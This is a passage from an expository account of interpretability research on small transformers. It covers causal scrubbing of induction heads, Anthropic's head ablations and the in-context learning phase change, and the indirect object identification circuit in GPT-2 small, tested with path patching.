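The test of the values gave the induction heads the right embeddings but took the first-layer heads' outputs from the other text. This recovered 90 percent of the benefit, so the induction heads mostly copy the embedding of the attended token. The same restriction on the queries recovered only 51 percent. The test of the keys was stricter. Only head 0.0 could pass on information about the right text, and only from the previous token. Its attention pattern came from the other text, so it could not adjust where it attended to suit the right one. The keys still recovered 79 percent.

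With all three restrictions in force, the score was 35 percent. If each restriction removed its own share of the remaining benefit, the score would be about the same, since $0.90 \times 0.51 \times 0.79 = 0.36$. There is thus no sign that combining the restrictions causes an additional failure, and the largest fault is in the account of the queries. When the researchers described the experiment to some members of Olsson's team, who knew these circuits well, and asked them to guess the outcome, the guesses were roughly right.

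### What the textbook circuit leaves out

The current token may still matter to the queries despite their poor score. First-layer heads often attend partly to their own position, where they write a fixed transformation of the current token. An induction head can learn to read this transformed copy along with the embedding. If scrubbing replaces the copy with one from another text, the query contains conflicting information about which token to look for. The researchers therefore let every first-layer head contribute to the queries and values from the current position, and to the keys from the previous position. They still took all the attention patterns from the other text. The combined score rose to 62 percent.

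They next allowed matches of more than one token, such as "D urs" in the Dursley example. Letting the queries and keys use the three most recent positions raised the score to 76 percent, and no smaller set of positions captured nearly all of the gain.

Much of the remaining shortfall came from heads 0.2, 0.5 and, less clearly, 0.1. Head 0.2, for example, attends from the word "Democratic" to every occurrence of "Democratic" in the text so far. In the first layer, attending to several copies of a token gives the same result as attending to one, because the values contain no information about position. But the tests used attention patterns from other texts, which pick out the wrong positions, and so destroyed information that the hypothesis was meant to preserve. When the researchers exempted these three heads and 0.0 from scrubbing in the queries and keys, the score reached 91 percent.

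They were not satisfied with this version, since it left half of the first-layer heads free to do anything. They replaced the exemption with a definite claim, that 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 matter to the queries only in so far as they behave as if they always attended to the current token. To test it, they split each head's output $h$ into two parts:

$$h = h_{\text{self}} + (h - h_{\text{self}})$$

Here $h_{\text{self}}$ is what the head would write if all its attention were on the current position. The split changes nothing in the intact model, but it let the researchers keep $h_{\text{self}}$ and take the remainder from the other text. They also restored the earlier restrictions on the keys, and the combined score was 86 percent. Most of the fall came from the keys. The queries accounted for only one point of loss compared with the exemption, so the claim about the three heads holds up well.

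The last variant accounted for irregularities in head 0.0, the previous-token head. In "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I", and at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself. The researchers listed several such exceptions. For each position, they then took the attention pattern from a text that matched the original in whether that position was an exception. This brought the combined score to 89 percent.

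| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute from the expected position | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the latest three positions | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads exempt from scrubbing | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Three heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
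| Exceptions allowed for the previous-token head | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the other three.

### Replacing the attention pattern itself

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis, also of Redwood, reported results that appear to support the textbook account much more strongly. He replaced a head's attention pattern with one produced by a simple rule, then compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head. In two-layer attention-only models, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the start of the text and to tokens that followed an exact match recovered about 65 percent. Including matches of two tokens recovered a further 10 percent.

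These results are compatible with the 35 percent because the two experiments test different claims. Scherlis supplied a finished attention pattern, so how the head would normally compute it didn't matter. In causal scrubbing, the head still had to compute its own pattern, but from restricted information. A head could follow the matching rule perfectly while forming its query partly from a first-layer copy of the current token. It would pass Scherlis's test because the rule predicts its attention pattern exactly, but fail the test of the textbook circuit because scrubbing replaces that copy.

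Scherlis also altered one head's attention pattern and left its values alone, whereas the 35 percent reflects three restrictions on two heads together. The percentages are on different scales, because his compare each substitution with ablating that one head, while the scrubbing scores compare each hypothesis with ablating both induction heads on filtered text. Even so, the results together suggest that the textbook account is more accurate about where an induction head attends than about how the head computes its attention pattern.

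### Parroting, and a measure that does not cancel

In Scherlis's experiment, matching rules still left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. Some of that quarter may be copying that needs no match. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They studied what appears to be the same Redwood model, with 0.0 again as the previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. They extended path patching to hypotheses with any number of paths, running the chosen paths on the right text and all the others on a different text.

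They also changed the measure. The causal scrubbing score compares average losses, so an accidental improvement on one token can hide damage to another. One of their texts mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A patched model that is worse at induction gives "Jazz" a higher probability and has a lower loss, which would count in favour of the hypothesis if one looked only at the average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging:

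$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{intact}} \rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}} \rvert}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when both induction heads run on another text. On this measure, the textbook circuit explained 64.1 percent for the values, 48.7 percent for the queries, 53.3 percent for the keys and 28.2 percent overall. The overall figure fell from 35 percent partly because the measure is stricter and partly because the researchers used all tokens, rather than only those after which induction tends to help. They then refined the explanation much as before. Allowing first-layer heads to contribute from the expected positions raised the overall figure to 48.6 percent, and allowing longer matches raised it to 55.2 percent.

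The patched model still tended to do worse than the original on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, in which it attends to tokens that tend to recur once they have appeared and copies them, whatever the current token is. Consistent with this, their hypothesis left 24 percent of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54 percent on tokens where copying of any kind helps. When they let the keys of 1.5 depend on the attended token itself, as parroting requires, the share of the effect explained across all tokens rose to 73.5 percent.

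The original 35 percent is a share of everything the two heads contribute on the filtered text, so even a perfect account of induction would score below 100 percent if one of the heads was also parroting.

### What a score cannot show

The score can exceed 100 percent when scrubbing removes something that was making the predictions worse, and it is negative when the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline. Redwood Research warned of a related problem with inhibitory circuits, which suppress a rule of thumb in cases where it would fail. On texts where the rule works, these circuits only make predictions worse. Scrubbing them improves performance, and this gain can hide the fact that the explanation omits some other component.

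Because errors can cancel, a false hypothesis can score 100 percent. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is two random bits and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model outputs the left bit, which is correct half the time. To test the false hypothesis that only the right bit matters, scrubbing keeps the right bit and draws the left one from another example. The output is then random relative to the right answer, so it is also correct half the time. The average loss is unchanged, even though the errors fall on different inputs.

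Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, and Redwood's researchers told them they had begun to do so. The argument for using the average loss is that it is often what one wants to explain. A measure that compared all of a model's outputs would also require explaining its random errors, including those that make no difference overall. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to explain performance on one collection of texts, but weaker when it is to predict what the model will do elsewhere, since effects that cancel on one collection may not cancel on another.

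Vague hypotheses are harder to guard against. For example, the hypothesis that every path matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100 percent without explaining anything. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same output, such as two methods of sorting a list, unless the hypothesis specifies their intermediate steps. A score is therefore informative only if we also know how much the hypothesis allowed the experimenter to replace, which is why the researchers preferred their 86 percent result to their 91 percent result.

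A more specific hypothesis usually scores lower, but not always. If two errors inside a model always take the same value, and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. A hypothesis that treats them as unrelated lets scrubbing draw them from different texts, which reduces the variance of the sum to 2. The scrubbed model is then less noisy than the real one and may perform better, even though the hypothesis misses a real connection. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. The researchers had no complete procedure for this, partly because an adversary might describe the model in a form that they could not combine with the original hypothesis.

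It is also unclear how bad a score of 35 percent is. According to *some common confusion about induction heads*, the textbook circuit is probably the best available explanation if the queries, keys and values may each have only one path. The same post leaves open whether that explanation is mostly true or covers only a small part of what the heads do. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote in a comment on the Redwood Research post that he most regretted thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to consider an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent. For lower scores, he proposed judging explanations by how useful they are, for instance in constructing inputs that make a model fail. In a later review he described the project's core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led his team to abandon the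 field.

The refinements kept the match between the current token and the token before the target, and mostly added routes by which information about the same few tokens reaches the induction heads. These changes raised the score from 35 to 86 percent, which suggests that the textbook induction circuit is incomplete rather than wrong, at least in this small model and on text chosen to favour induction.

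## Knocking out induction heads across many small models

Redwood Research's tests concerned two heads in one small model. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already used a cruder method to study how much of the in-context learning in transformers of any size comes from induction heads. They followed 34 models through training and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. They hypothesized that induction heads might supply most of the in-context learning in large models.

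Literal repetition could hardly account for that much in-context learning, so the hypothesis covers more than the textbook circuit. An induction head completes "A B ... A" with "B". Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models use the same kind of circuit to complete "A* B* ... A" with "B", where A* and B* only resemble A and B in the model's internal representation. A* might be the French word for A. Such a circuit could help with translation, or with a task the prompt demonstrates by example. The researchers measured in-context learning by the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, so "most" means most of that fall.

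### The models and the two scores

The small models have one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer, and come in versions with and without MLPs. The researchers trained each one on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots. A full-scale series ranges from a 4-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots per model. The rest are variants of the small models, some trained only on books and some with an altered architecture. Each model was trained only once.

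The researchers ablated heads only in the small models because of the compute required. The six attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so ablating each head at all 200 snapshots takes 50,400 experiments, each on 10,000 texts. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count $N$, and the compute for each ablation grows with $N$, so the total compute grows roughly as $N^{4/3}$. Running these ablations on a model a thousand times larger would take about ten thousand times as much compute.

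To decide which heads were induction heads, Olsson and colleagues scored every head on random tokens. For a sequence of $n$ tokens that appears twice, the prefix-matching score introduced earlier is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} A_{t,\,t-n+1}.$$

The original version repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the result over ten such texts. Each text began with a start token because some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored oddly low without one.

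The copying score tests whether a head's output favors the token it attends to. The researchers converted the head's output directly into logits, subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero. They then compared the rise in the attended token's logit with the rise for all tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to 1 (only the attended one). An induction head has to do well on both scores. In the small attention-only models, the two scores agreed closely with the eigenvalue measures of Elhage and colleagues. This gives some support for using the scores in models whose weights nobody can yet analyze that way.

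### The phase change

Early in training, the models' in-context learning improved abruptly. The fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context went from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place this "phase change" between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, although they give 1 to 3 billion in their notes on the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, had a visible bump. Unlike the other models, the one-layer model had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

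Changes in individual predictions also fit the explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". Induction would produce that mistake, but a general improvement in language modelling would not obviously do so.

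The timing is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, later found that the number of training tokens needed for induction heads to form is roughly proportional to

$$B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a training batch and $C$ is their length. Doubling the batch size delays the heads by about 55 percent in tokens, while model size makes no significant difference. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore belongs to Anthropic's training settings. Models that share those settings would form induction heads at about the same time anyway, so their agreement does not amount to dozens of independent coincidences.

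Olsson and colleagues raised other doubts about their own evidence. With 15 snapshots of a large model, two events can easily seem simultaneous. The phase change might also be when a model learns to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. And even if the score stays constant after the change, the mechanism behind it could still change. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving through training, so a further fall of 0.4 nats from there probably gets harder and may need a new mechanism.

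### Changing the architecture with smeared keys

Induction heads and in-context learning could change together because of a common cause, so the researchers deliberately changed how the heads could form. In the smeared-key models described earlier, each head can mix the previous position's key into the current one, so it can find the token that followed "urs" without help from a previous-token head. Each smeared model had a control with the same size, data and training, so any difference in in-context learning comes from the change to the keys or from chance, since each model was trained only once.

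The two main accounts predict different results. If induction is the main source of in-context learning, the phase change should appear in a one-layer model and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones. If induction is one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its control.

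This also partly answers the worry about a common cause. A one-layer model has no second layer to combine with the first, so its improvement cannot depend on a general ability to combine layers. Larger models could still develop other mechanisms once they have that ability. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they tested the change only on one- and two-layer models.

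### Two ways to ablate a head

Unlike smeared keys, which alter what a model can learn, ablation tests what a trained model uses. Olsson and colleagues describe two versions of zero ablation. In a full ablation, the ordinary kind, later components recompute their outputs. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researchers first run the intact model and record all its attention patterns. They then run it again with the ablated head's output set to zero and force every head to use its recorded pattern. Later heads read altered values but attend to the same positions. The main results come from this version.

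Holding the attention patterns fixed lets researchers attribute in-context learning to individual heads, as Elhage and colleagues did. In an attention-only model with fixed patterns, zeroing a head removes exactly the logit terms that include it, apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation. The direct path from embedding to logits depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads.

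As in the earlier experiment, the method misses anything a head does through later keys or queries. When the researchers ablate a previous-token head $p$ in a two-layer model, the logits at position $t$ lose

$$W_U h^p_t \;+\; \sum_g \sum_{s \le t} A^g_{t,s}\, W_U W^g_{OV}\, h^p_s ,$$

where $h^p_s$ is what $p$ writes at position $s$ and $g$ runs over the second-layer heads. The first part is the head's direct effect on the prediction, and the second is its effect through later heads' values. The patterns $A^g$ come from the intact run, so the head's contribution to the key at "ley" is still in place.

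Suppose there are 500 positions and the output of $p$ raises the score of "ley" by 8.4, giving it 90 percent of the induction head's attention. Suppose also that the induction head adds 5 to the logit of "ley" in proportion to that attention, and that $p$ affects the prediction in no other way.

| Ablation | Attention to "ley" | Amount added to the logit of "ley" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4.5 |
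| Previous-token head, full | 0.2% | 0.01 |
| Previous-token head, pattern-preserving | 90% | 4.5 |
| Induction head, either kind | 90% | 0 |

Pattern-preserving ablation makes the previous-token head look useless, even though the circuit cannot work without it. Preserving the patterns makes no difference when the induction head is ablated here, because there is no later head whose pattern could change. The same is true in all the small attention-only models, where induction heads form in the last layer. The published ablations are therefore a fair test of which heads write the in-context prediction, but they are poor at identifying all the heads it depends on.

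Describing an ablation as leaving attention "unchanged" can be misleading, because the description may cover only the ablated head. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes a head's output and leaves that head's queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. Attention in later heads can apparently still change, which would make this a full ablation in the sense used here.

### What the knock-outs showed

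In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers ablated every head one at a time, so they could compare induction heads with the others. For most of the other heads, ablation increased the in-context learning score.

That increase is possible because the score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. A model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of the language or by copying from the context. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for a score of 0.4. Ablating a head that handles grammar might raise the loss to 3.3 at the 50th token but only to 2.7 at the 500th, where there is more text to copy from. The score would rise to 0.6 even though the model predicts worse at both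 positions. Because some ablations raise the score instead of lowering it, we cannot treat their effects as shares of a fixed total.

Olsson and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on the 50th and 500th tokens. They recorded the loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at the start and end of the phase change. The difference between the two lists of losses is a vector that describes how the model's predictions changed. If $L$ is the list of losses for the intact snapshot and $L_{-h}$ the list with head $h$ ablated, the measure is

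$$\frac{L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}}}{\lVert L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}} \rVert} \cdot \left(L_{-h} - L\right).$$

Induction heads had negative values, which means that ablating them pushed predictions back towards their state before the phase change. This result is harder to get than a fall in one score, because the losses have to move in the right pattern across thousands of tokens.

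Two heads were exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and ablating it also had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from ablating the others. The researchers could not explain either head.

MLPs also make the results harder to interpret, because the heads' contributions are no longer additive. Removing an unimportant head can shift the inputs of later neurons enough to stop them working, which makes the head look important. Conversely, an MLP may normally use two heads but work with either one alone, so removing just one has little effect.

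Ablating one head at a time can understate the importance of heads with overlapping effects, even in models without MLPs. Suppose two induction heads each add 4 to the logit of the right token, and without them the model gives that token a probability of one half. Removing either head raises the loss by less than 0.02 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.69, so adding up the single ablations would miss about 95 percent of the joint effect. Because this error makes induction heads look less important than they are, it does not weaken the positive finding in small models, but it does mean that a small individual effect does not prove a head is unimportant.

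### How the evidence depends on model size

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for each kind of model. They also distinguished the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning from the claim that these heads contribute most of it. The first six rows below show how they graded each argument for the stronger claim.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
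|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | No evidence |
| Examples of more abstract copying | None | None | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | None | None | Analogy |
| **Overall: most in-context learning** | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |
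| **Overall: some in-context learning** | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |

The medium grade for large models looks generous because it rests on timing alone, measured from few snapshots. The similarity between large and small models adds some support. Both go through the same phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same in-context learning score, so these measurements show no sign that the mechanism changes with size. But larger models have many more heads, and other heads that combine layers could form at the same moment. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that, above some size, those heads might together account for more of the improvement in in-context learning than induction heads do.

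The score is also a doubtful guide to how large models use their context, because it is nearly the same at every model size. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, well before the range the score covers. Even a complete explanation of the 0.4 nats would not explain that advantage.

### Three heads in a large model

The researchers offered examples from their 40-layer model instead of ablations. They chose three heads that met the definition of an induction head when tested on random tokens, and examined what else those heads did.

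The first head, in layer 21, copies repeated text literally, with scores of 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. On the *Harry Potter* passage, it helps repeat the names and the phrase "a small son".

The second head is in layer 7. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier language that matches the next word of the translation, skipping forwards or backwards where the word order differs. Its prefix-matching score is high, at 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20, and it does not always raise the logit of the right word directly. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

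The third head matches lines by category. (The paper's table places it in layer 8 and its text in layer 26.) The prompt consists of lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number labels the line's category (a month or a colour paired with an animal or a fruit). At each colon, the head tends to attend to earlier lines of the same category, even when a line of another category shares one of the words. About 65 percent of its attention goes to the right places, compared with about 25 percent if it were spread evenly over the earlier labels, since the four categories are equally likely.

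Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might do both literal and abstract copying. The head may follow a general rule that includes literal copying as a special case, just as repeating a sentence is a trivial translation from English to English. Or earlier layers may give an English word and its French equivalent similar representations, so that the head's usual matching works for both.

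Both ideas are plausible, but the examples show only what the heads attend to and which logits they raise directly. Without an ablation, we do not know whether the model would translate worse without the layer 7 head. Even a later knock-out would be hard to interpret if one head does both jobs, because removing it would remove both, and a fall in performance would not show that the loss of literal copying was the cause.

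### How the claim grew

Olsson and colleagues describe their evidence for large models as "preliminary and indirect", but later accounts often leave out this qualification. Aoyama and colleagues say the paper holds that induction heads are "primarily responsible" for in-context learning in language models, and don't mention model size. Yin and Steinhardt describe a "prevailing view" that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning, and name Olsson and colleagues among its sources. This view also changes the measure of in-context learning from the loss difference to few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues are partly responsible for the change because they presented the category-matching head as a small case of learning a function from context, but none of their ablations measured few-shot accuracy.

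Yin and Steinhardt also ran the kind of ablations missing from the original study, using its measure, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads at a time by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. Some induction heads partly act as function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the prompt demonstrates, so the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads in place. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had no clearly greater effect than removing random heads.

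The result for small models is surprising because the original evidence for induction heads was strongest there. The two findings may still be compatible, since these models all have MLPs and the two teams ablated different sets of heads by different methods. For larger models, the experiments support the claim that induction heads contribute some of the fall in loss, but not that they contribute most of it. Few-shot accuracy in those models depended mainly on the function-vector heads.

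## The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

The ablations in the small models measured how much heads contribute to prediction across whole texts. With a narrower task, researchers can trace information from one head to the next until the model gives its answer. Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

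The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes according to the preprint's abstract, but 28 heads according to the abstract of the ICLR conference version. The heads listed in the preprint add up to 26, and later re-tests of the circuit use that number.

### The task and the three-name prompts

The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. Each prompt introduces two names and then repeats one of them as the subject of the last clause. The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. The main measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, so the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of prompts.

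GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49 percent, because words other than the two names can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit explains why the model predicts one name over the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar as the originals and also need a name at the end, so the average preserves that information. But no name occurs twice in them, so the average contains no information about which name is repeated in the original, or that one is repeated at all. They averaged over each template separately because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in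 another.

Every test of the circuit left the MLPs intact. In a separate check, removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes what the attention heads do when the MLPs are working normally.

### The seven classes of head

The table shows what each class does in the example sentence.

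| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the name occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
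| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly a higher logit for "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

**Duplicate-token heads** match the second "John" with the first and write information about the first one's position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies of the current token in repeated random sequences, so this behaviour is not limited to names. Head 0.10 does not do this in random sequences. In ordinary text it attends mostly to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier occurrence.

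**Previous-token heads** and **induction heads** work together as in the two-layer model, so an induction head at the second "John" attends to "went". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is repeated. A textbook induction head would instead raise the logit of "went" as the next token, which wouldn't help here because the sentence continues with "gave" and the answer comes several words later.

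Researchers found evidence for the pointer by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads together. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with the names in different places, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 percent as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same places, it was less than 8 percent as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore contribute almost entirely positional information to the task.

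Heads 5.5 and 6.9 still behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens, with two of the five highest prefix-matching scores in the model. A high score is therefore not enough to determine what a head contributes to a particular prediction. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode a position, and they did not examine the weights as Elhage and colleagues had.

**S-inhibition heads**, named after the subject of the sentence, move this information to the final "to". From that position, they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and read what the earlier heads wrote there (V-composition). Their output changes the queries of the name movers (Q-composition), which then attend less to "John".

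The output of the S-inhibition heads contains two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. The researchers separated them by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Exchanging the first two names, for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name unchanged. The average logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
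|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results approximately fit the sum $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than an absolute position, since patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance left the logit difference at 3.57.

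**Name movers** produce the answer by copying the name they attend to. They attend from "to" to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To test the copying, the researchers passed the representations of name tokens through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. This was true in more than 95 percent of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

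**Negative name movers** attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. **Backup name movers** contribute little until researchers knock out the name movers, then take over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect the model learned this redundancy because of dropout, a training method that disables parts of a network at random.

The backup heads are a looser class than the others. They are the eight heads outside the other classes that affected the logits by more than 2 percent after the knock-out, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

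Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent because of the backup heads. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, reports a similar result. Replacing each head's output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt had the largest effects for the same three name movers and two negative name movers. However, mean-ablating the three name movers together slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520. The paper notes that this does not show that the name movers are necessary, even though their attention and copying match the explanation well.

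### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. If the logit difference falls, the head may have acted on the logits directly or only through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these possibilities apart. It measures the effect of one sending head on a chosen receiver, such as the queries of the name movers or the final residual stream. The procedure has five steps:

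1. Run the model on an original prompt and on the matching three-name prompt, and save the outputs of all heads in both runs.
2. Run the model on the original prompt again, but give the sending head its output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its saved original output and let the MLPs recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that the receiver would compute from these altered inputs.
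4. Run the original prompt once more with everything normal except the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Later components recompute.
5. Measure the change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In step 2, the other heads' outputs stay fixed, so the change reaches the receiver only through direct connections. Connections through MLPs count as direct here because the researchers let the MLPs recompute.

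The researchers then worked backwards from the answer. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They called the first three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers. Next, they used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the values of those heads as the receiver, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Finally, they used the induction heads' keys at "went" and found the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

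Olsson and colleagues' pattern-preserving ablation would have missed part of this chain, because previous-token and S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. Path patching can test this connection because it can target a head's queries, keys and values separately.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers then tested the whole circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, which includes each head only at the positions where it is supposed to act. The circuit contains 1.1 percent of the model's head-position pairs. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every pair outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

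The faithfulness criterion requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small. The gap was 0.46 and $F(M)$ is 3.56, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

But a faithful circuit may leave out something the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. The completeness criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

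$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. Even if each head is counted only once, there are 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so the researchers could test only a sample. The scores were small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class at once. They then built up sets step by step, each time adding the head whose removal made the most difference among a random selection of candidates. The highest score for these sets was 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

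The circuit therefore fails the completeness test, and it is hard to tell what is missing. The sets of heads that exposed the failure mixed several classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is a poor guide. The researchers left out the negative and backup name movers and some of the less clear heads in other classes. The remaining 13 heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, much better than the full circuit's 0.46. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes easily showed that this circuit was incomplete. It scored well partly because it omitted the heads that lower the correct name's logit.

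The minimality criterion requires every component to matter. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be a set $K$ of other components such that

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

is large. The set $K$ is needed because a second head may hide the effect of removing the first. Every head had a score of at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference. Duplicate-token head 0.1 scored highest, since removing it after the other two heads in its class lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely passed. Even after the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative name movers, taking out either head only lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

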